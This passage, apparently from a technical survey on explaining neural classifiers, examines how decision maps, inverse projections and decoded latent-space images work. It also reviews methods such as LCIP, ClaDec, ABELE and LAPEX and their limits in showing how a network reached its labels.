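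The classes occupy volumes in that space, and the map shows only where the surface cuts through them. The true border between two classes is also a surface, so the map shows only the line where the two surfaces cross. If they don't cross, the border doesn't appear on the map.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2024), Wang and Telea tested whether the same is true in more dimensions, where nobody can check by eye. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which a set of points varies around a given location. A curled sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room still has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

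For each point, their program took the 120 nearest neighbours and applied PCA. It sorted the directions by their share of the variance, λ_1, λ_2 and so on, and counted how many it needed to explain 95%:

ID = the smallest d for which λ_1 + … + λ_d > 0.95

If the shares are 0.60, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01, the first two add up to 0.97 and the intrinsic dimension is 2. The table shows the average for the original data and for the same data after each method projected them onto the plane and back.

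| Data | Numbers per sample | Original | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Synthetic | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Smartphone motion | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

Wang and Telea repeated the estimate for the full grid of 500 by 500 pixels. DBM and SDBM had a dimension of exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.20 and reached 9 near some data points, but when Wang and Telea enlarged two of these areas, the dimension there fell to nearly 2. DeepView's surface is therefore more crumpled than the other two, but still two-dimensional.

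The estimates are rough. The method estimated 66 dimensions for data built to have 100, and 53 for the digits, where earlier studies found between 13 and 33. Even the lowest of these figures is far above what the maps cover, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

The result was predictable for DBM and SDBM, because an ordinary neural network can stretch distances only by a limited factor and so can't turn a plane into anything more than a surface. Wang and Telea argue that the result isn't obvious, citing space-filling curves, which twist so much that a line covers a whole square, and similar surfaces, but an ordinary network can't produce these. The measurements also show that the surfaces from DBM and SDBM don't fold tightly enough to fill more of the space at the scale of a pixel.

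A map drawn on a surface can leave out nearly all of a high-dimensional space. For example, dividing each side of a ten-dimensional cube into ten parts gives ten billion small cells. A flat slice, on which two coordinates vary and the other eight stay fixed, passes through only 100 of them, or one in 100 million. A crumpled surface could reach more, but even if all 250,000 pixels of a 500 by 500 map fell in different cells, the map would reach only one cell in 40,000.

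The slice is also typically far from the cells it misses. A random point in the cube is typically 0.91 from the centre (the square root of 10/12). If the slice runs through the centre, a random point is typically 0.82 from the slice (the square root of 8/12), so showing a whole slice instead of a single point brings the map only slightly closer to the rest of the cube.

Now suppose a classifier labels a point A if its third coordinate is above 0.8, and B otherwise. Class A fills a fifth of the cube, but if the slice holds the third coordinate at 0.5, the whole map is B's colour. An input with a third coordinate of 0.79 is only 0.01 from a different label, but the map doesn't show that the decision was close.

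Real inputs don't fill a cube evenly, so this is too pessimistic for some data. Wang suggests that if the data lie near a surface, the methods should work well and give similar maps. In the last hidden layer of a three-class network, only two directions affect the label, so a slice along them would miss nothing relevant to it. But none of the three methods is designed to place its surface where the classifier's borders are.

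### One classifier, several maps

In a space with ten or more dimensions, many different surfaces can pass near the same data. Wang and Telea (2025), in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, added iLAMP, RBF and iMDS to the earlier three inverse projections. RBF uses radial basis functions to fit a smooth surface exactly through every data point, while iMDS works out each pixel's vector from its distances to randomly chosen data points.

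One comparison used three measurements of 100 irises from two species, so it could be checked by eye. Logistic regression separates the species with a flat border, but the maps from DeepView and iLAMP showed a complicated, broken one. A reader would have concluded that this simple classifier followed a complicated rule.

Maps can also hide complexity. A decision tree trained on the same flowers gave one species two separate regions. In the 2024 study, only DBM's map showed both. For the 2025 study, Wang and Telea replaced UMAP in DBM with multidimensional scaling, a projection designed to preserve distances. None of the six maps then showed the split. The classifier's second region still existed, but the surfaces no longer passed through it in a way that revealed it.

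All six methods essentially produced surfaces in higher dimensions too. The pixels in the iMDS map varied in many directions, but only because of noise, and the handwritten digits the team reconstructed with it were unrecognisable. A high intrinsic dimension alone therefore doesn't show that a map covers the data.

The other methods traded off smoothness against precision. DBM and SDBM produced smooth surfaces that only approximated the data points. iLAMP passed exactly through the points but broke up the surface between them, and DeepView produced sharp creases. Wang and Telea recommend DBM, SDBM and UMAP with RBF, the smoother methods, because their maps are easier to interpret and don't change drastically when the classifier changes slightly.

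Their preference rests partly on how the maps look, and they acknowledge that they didn't test the maps in practical use. Smoothness is a fair criterion for logistic regression, whose border is flat, but a decision tree's border has corners that a faithful map should show. RBF also has an advantage for explaining individual predictions. Its surface passes through every data point used to build it, so the exact position of each of those points has the colour of its predicted label, though this isn't guaranteed for new inputs.

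Using more than two coordinates often solves only part of the problem. When the team gave DBM and SDBM up to 25, the intrinsic dimension of the reconstructed data rose at first but levelled off at around 10 to 20 coordinates for DBM and about 5 for SDBM, often at a value well below the intrinsic dimension of the original data. People also can't view a map with 25 coordinates.

### Moving the surface

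If one surface can't cover the space, the user could move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) introduces an inverse projection that allows this. The name stands for loss-controlled inverse projection, where the "loss" is the information lost when a point is projected onto the plane.

LCIP tries to recover this information and store it separately. An encoder network turns each data point x into 16 extra numbers, z. A decoder then rebuilds the point from z and its position y on the plane. So that z doesn't simply repeat what the position already says, another network tries to predict y from z, and the encoder and decoder train to make it fail. They minimise

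J = L_rec − λ L_adv

where L_rec is the error in the rebuilt point, L_adv is the other network's error in predicting the position, and λ sets the balance between them. On digits projected with UMAP, a separate test network could explain 90% of the variation in position from z when the team trained without the second term, but only 3% with it. On digits projected with t-SNE, the position then mostly determined which digit the decoder drew, and z determined the handwriting.

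A blank pixel has no data point and so no z of its own. LCIP interpolates one from the z values of the data points. Without further input from the user, this gives a fixed surface like those of the other methods.

To move the surface, the user picks a source position s on the map and a target, which is any data point. At each position p, LCIP then changes z to

z(p) + α K(p) (z_target − z_source), with K(p) = exp(−‖p − s‖² / 2σ²)

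The slider α sets how far the surface moves towards the target, or away from it if α is negative. K reduces the change with distance from the source. It falls from 1 at the source to 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ, so a small σ makes a local bump and a large one moves most of the surface.

The team demonstrated this on a decision map of six synthetic classes in three dimensions. With α at 0.9, the surface bulged towards the target, and at −0.8 it bulged the other way. Each change altered the coloured regions and revealed parts of the classifier's behaviour that the fixed map had not shown. On real data, the team combined the surfaces from 50 slider settings, and the intrinsic dimension rose from about 2 to about 3, so one slider adds roughly one dimension. The team expects extra targets to increase the dimension further, but measured the effect of only one.

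For a single prediction, the most useful target may be the input itself. If the source is the input's position and α is 1, the decoder receives both that position and the information the projection lost, so the surface should pass very close to the input. In the small network, this would be like giving the pixel at (1.5, 1) a third value of 2 instead of 4. The dot with label A would then lie on A's colour, and the map around it would show a slice through the input. Wang and colleagues used this setting to correct reconstructed animal photographs but did not try it on a decision map.

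LCIP also generates more believable inputs. In the gaps between clusters of digits, the older methods often produced grey smudges or shapes that were not digits, and colouring a map by the classifier's response to those images reveals little about how it handles real handwriting. LCIP's images mostly looked like digits. When 15 people tried to tell its animal faces from real photographs, they were right 39.67% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

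Each view is still a surface, and distances on it are not to scale. In the ten-dimensional cube, a slider with ten settings reaches 1,000 of the ten billion cells. Covering all eight missing directions at ten settings each would take 100 million maps. With LCIP, the user chooses which maps to view and can stop at the one whose borders best support a conclusion already reached. Choosing the target before seeing the colours would reduce this risk.

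The 15 participants also used the sliders to edit pictures. All of them succeeded in giving one dog another dog's smile, but most failed to transfer the smile to a cat, and many struggled at first to understand what α and σ did. None used the sliders to explain a classifier's decision, so it remains unknown whether people can keep track of a map that changes as they move the sliders.

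## Turning positions in latent space back into inputs

A decision map assigns an input to every position for the classifier to label, and a person can look at these inputs too. A blank patch between the 7s and the 9s is easier to interpret once someone has seen the digit that belongs there. A decoder can produce this digit from the latent vector. Some methods decode the classifier's own latent vectors. Others train a second model, explore its latent space (the proxy latent space), and use the classifier only to label the decoded images.

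### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the reconstruction error, usually the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. This training does not control what the decoder produces at positions where no training image was encoded. For example, if two images of a 7 are encoded at 1 and 5 on some axis, position 3 may decode to noise.

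The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, reduces this problem. For each latent number, its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the number at random around the mean:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. *Provenance Networks* (2025) explains that writing the draw this way lets training adjust both the encoder and the decoder despite the random step. The decoder receives a slightly different position each time the same image passes through the encoder, so it has to learn to produce similar images at neighbouring positions.

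The encoder could escape this by making every σ tiny, so the loss includes a penalty:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β × ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1)

The first term is the reconstruction error, where x̂ is the rebuilt image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. The divergence is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, but then the latent vector carries no information about the image. The divergence term pulls all images towards the same region, while the reconstruction error keeps different images apart.

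The weight β sets the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalty. A latent number with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82, which rises to 13.1 when β is 16. Using that number then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 13.1. A high β therefore gives a smoother latent space, often with separate features on separate axes, but blurrier images.

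*Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, by Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, uses this smoothness to show what each axis means. Its interface shows a grid of decoded images, with one latent number changing along each row. In its "Identikit Game", the user turns one image into another, such as an 8 into a 5, by repeatedly choosing the preview closest to the target. Someone who sees a face gradually smile along one row can call that axis "smiling" without knowing anything about the numbers. But the axis shows what the autoencoder has learned about faces, and a separate classifier may not use smiles at all.

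### Decoding the classifier's own latent vectors

The most direct way to connect the images to the classifier is to use the classifier as the encoder. Schneider and Vlachos (2022) do this with ClaDec in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. They keep the trained classifier fixed, record one layer's latent vectors, and train a decoder to rebuild the original images from those vectors. If a shirt's stripes are missing from the decoded image, the layer may have discarded them.

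The stripes may also be missing because the decoder is bad at reproducing them. ClaDec therefore adds a reference image from an ordinary autoencoder of the same design, whose encoder is trained to preserve the image instead of classifying it. If the stripes appear in the reference but not in the ClaDec image, the classifier is the more likely cause. When both images lack stripes, the comparison can't show whether the classifier discarded them.

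In one example, the classifier mistook a handwritten 9 for a 7. Decoding successive layers showed where the digit changed. The image decoded from two layers before the class scores still looked like a 9. In the next layer's image the loop had opened further, and the image decoded from the scores was a 7. A latent-space plot would have shown only a dot moving towards the 7s.

Schneider and Vlachos tested whether the decoded images preserve what the classifier needs by training new classifiers on them and on the reference images. The table shows their results for ResNet-10, a small image classifier.

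| Images | Decoded layer | Error, ClaDec | Error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec images | Accuracy, reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Before the class scores | 0.022 | 0.0006 | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Clothing | Class scores | 0.144 | 0.029 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Before the class scores | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class scores | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |

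In five of the six combinations of two networks and three data sets, ClaDec images decoded from the layer before the class scores were less like the originals but easier to classify, which suggests that they keep the differences between classes and lose other detail. This pattern failed in four of the six combinations when the images were decoded from the class scores, so those images are a weaker basis for an explanation.

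A recognisable decoded image is no evidence that the network has learned anything. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded images from an untrained classifier with random weights, the reconstruction error was 5.4, lower than the 6.1 after full training. Random weights preserve much of an image. Rauber and colleagues similarly found that digits were already grouped by class before training.

A decoded image can also show features that did not affect the label. In the small example network, the vectors (1.5, 1, 4) and (2.5, 3, 6) give identical probabilities, but a decoder could turn them into visibly different images. The decoder also fills in details that usually accompany the objects in an image. When a photograph of a palm tree on a beach was decoded, the blue sky remained but greenery replaced the sand. Schneider and Vlachos infer that the classifier did not use the sand as evidence of a beach.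 However, the decoder might have included the sky only because most palm trees in the training data have sky behind them.

Missing detail is ambiguous too, because a decoder that minimises squared error outputs an average when different inputs share a latent vector. If half the handbags with a given vector are black and half are white, the decoder outputs a grey one. The grey means that the vector doesn't determine the shade, not that the classifier was given a grey bag.

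Schneider and Vlachos can also train the decoder partly on whether the classifier gives the decoded image the correct label. A weight α, from 0 to 1, sets how much this counts. Raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the images from 88.2% to 90.1%, with only slightly worse reconstructions. At α = 1 the accuracy was 90.3%, but people could no longer recognise the images, so the classifier's label alone is a poor guide to whether a decoded image makes sense.

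The same approach works on much larger networks. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families of general-purpose image encoders with the same design. SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images, and its latent vectors gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested. The paper also found a single rotation-like operation on the latent vectors that swapped red and blue in the decoded image. The decoded image shows what this change in latent space means, but explaining a label would still require checking whether the same change alters a classifier's logits.

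### What people saw in the decoded images

Schneider and Vlachos asked 59 people, most of whom didn't know what deep learning was, to compare clothing images with their ClaDec versions. Each person described what the AI had kept and lost in five pairs, which gave 295 answers. Overall shape came up in 66% of the answers, particular features in 40%, colour or grey tone in 29%, and pattern or texture in 24%. People who mentioned shape nearly always said the AI had kept it.

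The team judged 98% of the answers valid, meaning that they described visible differences. This standard was easy to meet, because participants only had to compare two pictures and the instructions had already suggested looking at shape, texture and grey tone. Participants didn't see the reference images, so they couldn't tell the classifier's omissions from the decoder's faults. They also didn't have to predict a label. The study shows that lay people can describe the images, but not whether they understand the classifier any better afterwards.

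A few participants' answers hint at how decoded images could mislead people. One participant couldn't tell what the original image showed but easily recognised a dress in the decoded version. A decoder can make a doubtful label look obvious by replacing odd features with typical ones.

### Decoding a path across the classifier's border

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, use the classifier's own latent space to show how an image would have to change to get another label. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the flat border between two classes in the last hidden layer as a mirror. It moves the latent vector straight towards the border and out the other side:

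h(k) = h − 2k d u

Here d is the distance to the border, u is the direction of length 1 that points away from it on the original side, and k runs from 0 to 1. For the example input, (1.5, 1, 4), and the border between C and A, this gives:

| k | Latent vector | Logits of A, B, C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1, 4) | 7, 5, 8 | C |
| 0.5 | (1.9, 1, 3.8) | 7.6, 4.8, 7.6 | Tie between A and C |
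| 1 | (2.3, 1, 3.6) | 8.2, 4.6, 7.2 | A |

The method determines where the label changes before it generates any images. A decoder then turns each vector into an image, and training pushes the classifier to give that image the same probabilities as the vector. Without this training, an image decoded from a vector on A's side could still get the label C.

The classifier can give an image the label its latent vector predicts even when nothing visible in the image explains that label. On digits, the first images past the border had small, sensible edits, such as an erased line. On clothing, most still looked like the original class. Chowdhury and colleagues call these images adversarial, meaning that changes too slight to notice had fooled the classifier. Yet 99% of the first images past the border kept their new label after being blurred to remove such changes, so the blur test doesn't detect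 every adversarial image. Larger values of k gave clearer changes.

With larger images, the decoded pictures became blurry or artificial because the last hidden layer had lost the fine detail. The team restored this detail by editing information from earlier layers and passing it to the decoder. The pictures improved, but they now include information that the latent vector does not contain.

### ABELE's examples and counter-examples

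Decoding a classifier's own latent vectors requires access to its layers, and some classifiers, such as random forests, have none. A proxy needs only images and the labels the classifier gives them. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) uses a proxy in its method, ABELE. The proxy is an adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the VAE's penalty with a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish encoded images from random draws from a chosen distribution, and the encoder learns to make them hard to distinguish.

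To explain the label of one image, ABELE proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the image as a latent vector of 4 numbers for digits, 8 for clothing or 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Generate many latent vectors around it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, so that some keep the classifier's label and others change it.
3. Discard vectors that the discriminator rejects, then decode the rest into images.
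4. Ask the classifier to label these images.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts the labels from the latent vectors.
6. Read off the rule that covers the original image, and the rules for other labels that break as few of its conditions as possible.
7. Generate new latent vectors that satisfy these rules, and decode them into examples of the same class and counter-examples from others.

For a handwritten 9, the tree's rule might be that the label is 9 if the first latent number is above 0.3 and the second is below 1.1. The closest rule for a 4 might change only the first condition. Readers can't interpret either rule until ABELE decodes images that satisfy it. In one explanation, the examples included 9s that looked a lot like 4s but had a closed loop, while a counter-example with a gap at the top was labelled 4. This suggests that the gap affects the classifier's decision.

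ABELE also compares the original image with its same-class examples pixel by pixel and takes the median difference. The resulting heatmap shows where the image can vary and keep its label. For instance, a boot could have a higher neck.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the tree agreed with the classifier on the decoded images. Compared with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one input, ABELE agreed more often with random forests, but slightly less often with neural networks. Each method's score covers only the images that method generated. A tree can match the classifier perfectly on decoded images even if the decoder has removed the feature that determined the original image's label.

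The team didn't test the explanations on people in this paper, though researchers later used ABELE in a survey about skin lesions. Instead, the team trained a simple classifier that gives each new image the label of its nearest example. With one to four examples, the classifier did better using ABELE's examples than using real images chosen by two standard methods, but the advantage disappeared with more. This shows that ABELE's examples are typical of their classes, which is useful but doesn't show that they explain a particular decision.

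### Moving a dot by changing the input

Tabular data about people is easier to edit directly than photographs. *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space* (Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues, 2022) presents an explorer that lets users change features such as age or ticket class with sliders and watch the input's dot move across a two-dimensional latent space. The latent space comes from a proxy model, a conditional VAE, which receives the classifier's label along with the features, so inputs with the same label tend to group together.

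Arrows show how each feature contributes to the dot's position. Each arrow's horizontal and vertical components are one feature's Shapley values for those coordinates. The arrows run end to end from the position of an average input to the dot. If the average is at (0, 0), and age contributes (0.4, 0.1) and ticket class (0.2, −0.5), the dot is at (0.6, −0.4).

Bodria and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,310 Titanic passengers, with a classifier that predicted who survived. Raising a man's title moved his dot from a group of mostly predicted deaths to one of mostly predicted survivors. Because the arrow for sex was short, they concluded that the classifier used only title. But the arrows explain the proxy's coordinates, not the classifier's output. Title and sex are closely related in this data, so the proxy could place passengers by title even if the classifier relied on sex. Changing each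 feature separately and measuring how the classifier's probability changes would test the conclusion directly. The team planned a user survey but didn't report one.

### LAPEX: a grid, a slider and triangles

LAPEX lets the user explore a proxy latent space freely. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) train its VAE on the same images as the classifier. For digits, β is 16 and the latent vector has two numbers, so each dot can be plotted directly at its latent position. For clothing, β is 8 and the vector has 16 numbers, so LAPEX uses PCA to project the vectors onto a plane. Each dot can show three colours, one for the true label and two for the classifier's labels for the original image and its reconstruction.

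The latent grid is a decision map that fills in the space between the dots. It uses the VAE's decoder to produce an image for each position, with stronger colour for higher confidence. For digits, the grid covers the whole two-dimensional latent space within its frame. For clothing, it shows only one flat slice of a 16-dimensional space, so, like other decision maps, it leaves out the rest of that space.

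The user can also pick two grid positions and move a slider between them. LAPEX decodes each position along the way, and the classifier labels the result.

LAPEX keeps the exploration closer to real data by connecting selected examples, including typical and unusual ones, into a mesh of triangles. For each triangle, it averages the three corners' latent vectors, decodes the average into an image, and colours the whole triangle by the classifier's label for that image. The colour is easy to read but is based on one image, so a triangle labelled "coat" may contain an area of pullovers. LAPEX can also display images halfway between two examples along the triangles' edges.

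After users asked for a closer view of two classes at a time, the team added a version that doesn't use PCA. It shifts each latent number by 3 in both directions, decodes the results, and selects the two numbers that change the images most. The team hasn't tested this version with users, and because it selects numbers by how much the images change, it can miss a small change that flips the label.

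### From a 7 to a 9

To see what the slider can show, suppose a 7 has the latent position (−1, 0.5) and a 9 has the position (1, 1.5). At slider setting t, the position is (1 − t) times the first plus t times the second. The results might look like this:

| t | Position | Decoded image | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0.5) | A plain 7 | 7, 99% |
| 0.25 | (−0.5, 0.75) | A 7 with a hook at the left | 7, 93% |
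| 0.5 | (0, 1) | A loop with a gap | 7, 62% |
| 0.75 | (0.5, 1.25) | A closed loop, more upright | 9, 91% |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | A plain 9 | 9, 99% |

The labels are the classifier's actual outputs for these images. It labeled the third image a 7 and the fourth a 9, so at least one border lies between them. With finer steps, the user might find the change at t = 0.56.

That number depends on the chosen 9, on how fast the decoded images change along the line, and on the route, so it is not a distance to the border. The endpoint matters even without a decoder. In the small example network, the example input is 0.45 from the border with A by the shortest path. The label changes after 0.5 on a straight line towards (2.5, 1, 4) and after 0.71 on one towards (4.5, 4, 4), though both points have the label A. A line in a proxy has no fixed relation to the classifier's latent space, so it may bend there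 or cross the same border several times.

Knowing where the classifier's decision changes doesn't identify the cause either, because the loop closed and the digit became more upright between the third and fourth images. Closing the loop in the original image without changing the slant, then running the classifier again, would show whether the loop alone is enough to change the decision.

The slider starts from the VAE's reconstruction of the user's 7, not the original image. The classifier can give the reconstruction a different label, in which case the path explains a decision that the classifier didn't make about the original.

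### Checking the proxy

Vanbrabant and colleagues train several VAEs with different β values and latent sizes, then choose among them using three kinds of check.

The first is reconstruction quality, which they measure with pixel error and the Fréchet Inception Distance, a comparison of the overall statistics of real and generated images. The error should be measured on images not used in training, because training images can make reconstruction look far better than it is. In the ABELE paper, the autoencoder's error on digits was 39.8 on training images and 43.6 on new ones, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it rose from 20.3 to 45.1.

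A reconstruction with a small pixel error can still lose the feature that decided the label. In the backdoor experiment by Schulz and colleagues, a tiny pattern in the corner made the network label bags as trousers. A VAE could reconstruct the bag almost perfectly but leave out the pattern, and the network would then correctly label the image as a bag. The second kind of check detects this change in label. Fidelity accuracy is the share of inputs that keep their label after reconstruction, much like data consistency for a decision map.

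A high average can include exceptions, so a user examining a single input should check whether its reconstruction gets the same label and a similar probability. LAPEX's three-coloured dots show when the label has changed. The team also uses ShapGAP, a measure based on Shapley values, because two images can get the same label for different reasons.

The third check measures how well the proxy preserves relative distances. It takes three random inputs and determines whether the second or third is closer to the first, once using the classifier's logits and once using the VAE's latent vectors. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets for which the two answers agree, and guessing would give about 50%. Because the check uses logits, a proxy can score lower for ignoring differences that don't affect the prediction. For example, the logits (7, 5, 8) and (11, 9, 12) are 6.9 apart but give identical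 probabilities.

These checks can conflict, so the team picks a VAE that matches the classifier well without giving up too much image quality. The paper doesn't give scores for its two proxies, so it's hard to judge how far to trust the images they produce. All the checks also start from real inputs, while the grid and the slider mostly show positions between those inputs.

### Images unlike any training data

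A decoder returns an image for any position, and the classifier labels any image. At the edge of the grid, the image may not resemble real clothing or handwriting, but a softmax classifier can still give one class a probability close to 1. A strongly coloured region may therefore contain only images the classifier was not meant to handle. This is a practical danger because LAPEX's user study asked people to judge which regions to trust.

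Staying between known examples helps but doesn't remove the problem. Interpolation isn't guaranteed to stay in a relevant part of the data, as Vanbrabant and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations, although they say elsewhere that it always does. A line from a sneaker to a dress, for example, has to pass through something that is neither. ABELE's discriminator rejects some vectors, but it evaluates the latent position, so a position it accepts can still decode to a strange image. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each is from the nearest real example.

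They also warn that the proxy does not faithfully represent the classifier's decision space. The VAE learns from the training images without using the classifier, so plots for two classifiers with completely different rules would have dots in the same places and differ only in colour. Distances and directions in the proxy describe how the images vary, and the classifier may respond strongly to a variation that the proxy barely represents.

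The proxy also can't easily separate things that always occur together. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a VAE will tend to draw grass under every cow, and paths through its latent space are unlikely to show a cow on a beach. The user would see the animal and the grass fade together as the label changed from "cow", and might attribute the change to the animal rather than the grass.

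Schneider and Vlachos suggest generating examples like ABELE's from the classifier's own latent space, which would focus the examples on differences that affect its decisions. But their decoder would still learn from the same photographs, so it would probably also generate the cow on grass.

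## Whether the plot reflects how the network decided

A plot of latent space shows only how the latent vectors are arranged, even if it preserves every distance between them. The network's last layer determines the label using weighted sums of the numbers in each vector, so a dot's position explains its label only if the arrangement reflects what those sums depend on.

### What training does to the last hidden layer

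The classes separate in the last hidden layer because training rewards it. The usual loss for one input is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If C is correct for the example vector (1.5, 1, 4), the loss is −ln 0.705 = 0.35. The direction in latent space that lowers it fastest is

w_C − Σ_k p(k) w_k = (0, 0, 2) − (0.52, 0.04, 1.71) = (−0.52, −0.04, 0.29)

Training moves the latent vector roughly this way indirectly, by adjusting the earlier layers. The first unit, which favours A, falls, and the third, which favours C, rises. Over many images and steps, each class moves to its own side of the borders. A Utrecht University plot of handwritten digits shows this by tracing each image's path as training proceeds. The paths start jumbled together in the centre and fan out into separate classes.

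A plot of a network's output adds almost nothing to the predicted label. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* includes a t-SNE map of a CIFAR-10 classifier's class probabilities. The map has ten separate clusters, and some cats lie at one end of the dog cluster. The network had mistaken these cats for other animals with high confidence, so their position shows only that it made an error, not why.

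The last hidden layer is only one linear step before the output, so a plot of it adds little to the label. Someone who asks why the network classified a photograph as a dog learns little more from seeing its point among those of other dogs. The nearby points could also show which dogs it resembles, but training tends to erase differences between images of the same class.

### What the earlier layers show

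The same paper followed photographs of clothing through a network of 177 layers. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with handles well above the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and merged by layer 163 or 173, since the loss doesn't reward the network for telling two kinds of bag apart. A plot of layer 49 would suggest that a purse got its label by resembling other purses, and a plot of layer 173 that it got its label by resembling bags in general.

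Plots of successive layers also show the order in which the network separates the classes. Trousers were already separate at layer 17. Sandals were separate from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. Shirts, coats and pullovers separated only near layer 173, and were also among the classes the network confused most. It labelled 987 of 1,000 trousers correctly but only 768 of 1,000 shirts. An engineer who follows one dot through these plots can see roughly when it joined its class, which a plot of the last hidden layer can't show.

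But a layer can hold the information needed for a label before any clusters appear in the plot. For the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's output. The classifiers' accuracy on new images rose until layer 30 and hardly improved after that. In the t-SNE plot of layer 30, the classes still overlapped a lot, and cats and dogs remained connected even at layer 56. A clear pattern at an early layer may also have no effect on the label, as with the two kinds of bag.

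### Same labels, different plot

Two networks can give every input the same label and still produce different plots. Suppose the example network's earlier layers made the third unit's value ten times larger, and the last layer divided that unit's weights by ten. Every logit would stay the same, but the distances would not:

| Other input, in the original units | Label | Original distance from the example | Distance after rescaling |
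|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1, 3.8) | C | 0.2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 1, 4) | A | 1 | 1 |

The example's nearest neighbour changes from a C to an A, although nothing about the decision has changed.

The same plot can also come from a network that gives different labels. If the first and third units swapped values in every latent vector while the weights stayed the same, all distances would be unchanged. The example would become (4, 1, 1.5), and the network would label it A, with logits 9.5, 2.5 and 3.

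Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found both kinds of mismatch by analysing two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulating nonlinear ones. They also found that networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights have to use representations specific to the task. The rescaled network is more sensitive to such changes than the original. An error of 0.1 in C's weight on the third unit changes C's logit by 4 in the rescaled network, but by only 0.4 in the original. The arrangement in a robust network is therefore less arbitrary, but an engineer still has to test whether it matches the decisions.

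### Predicting the label from the neighbours

The simplest test hides the network's label for an input and tries to predict it from the labels of its nearest neighbours. It is worth doing this once with the nearest dots on the map and once with the nearest latent vectors. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) uses a related score, the neighbourhood hit, to judge t-SNE plots of hidden layers:

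NH = (1/n) Σ_i (number of i's k nearest neighbours in the same class as i) / k

Rauber and colleagues measured a score of this kind for digits, 98.36%, using the true classes and six neighbours. A test of an explanation of the network's decisions should use the classes the network predicted.

If map neighbours predict the labels much better than latent neighbours do, the projection has added separation that the latent space lacks, and if they do much worse, it has lost some. When both predict well, inputs that lie close together usually get the same label. The plot is then consistent with the network's decisions, but it doesn't show how the network made them, because the network doesn't work by looking up neighbours. Both scores need a baseline, since always guessing the same label is right 90% of the time if 90% of inputs have that label.

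An average over all classes can hide large differences between them. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, therefore examine one class at a time, using the latent vectors without a projection. For each input, they go through the other inputs from nearest to farthest and record the rank of the first one from a different class. If the nearest four are C, C, C and A, a C's rank is 4. They divide this by the number of inputs in the class, so with 80 inputs the value is 0.05. The skewness of these values, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is, sorts the classes into three patterns:

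| Pattern | Values | Skewness | Arrangement of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured | Mostly low | Above 0.5 | Several clusters with other classes in between |
| Overlapped | Spread evenly | −0.5 to 0.5 | Partly mixed with other classes |
| Clustered | Mostly high | Below −0.5 | One compact group |

The team chose the thresholds from its own observations. On 1,280 photographs from 16 classes, the pattern varied considerably from class to class within the same network. The fact that a dot lies among its own class therefore means less if that class is scattered in small groups.

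Kotyan and colleagues stress that their method doesn't measure accuracy. A network can label every input in a class correctly even if those inputs form several clusters, provided the clusters are well separated from other classes. Ranks also don't show how far away the neighbours are, so an input with no close neighbours can still get a high value.

### Repeating the plot with an untrained network

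Some of the agreement between neighbours and labels comes from the images themselves, as Rauber and colleagues found with digits. An engineer can find out how much by giving the same network random weights, running the same images through it, and repeating the plot with the same settings.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applies this control to photographs of cats and cars, each described by 16 numbers. On the t-SNE map, a dot's nearest neighbour shared its class 78% of the time for the trained network and about 62% for the untrained one. If the two classes are equally common, guessing would give 50%, so the untrained network was already about 12 points above chance, compared with 28 for the trained one. The textbook describes the untrained plot as having no visible structure, so the plots need to be compared numerically as well as by eye.

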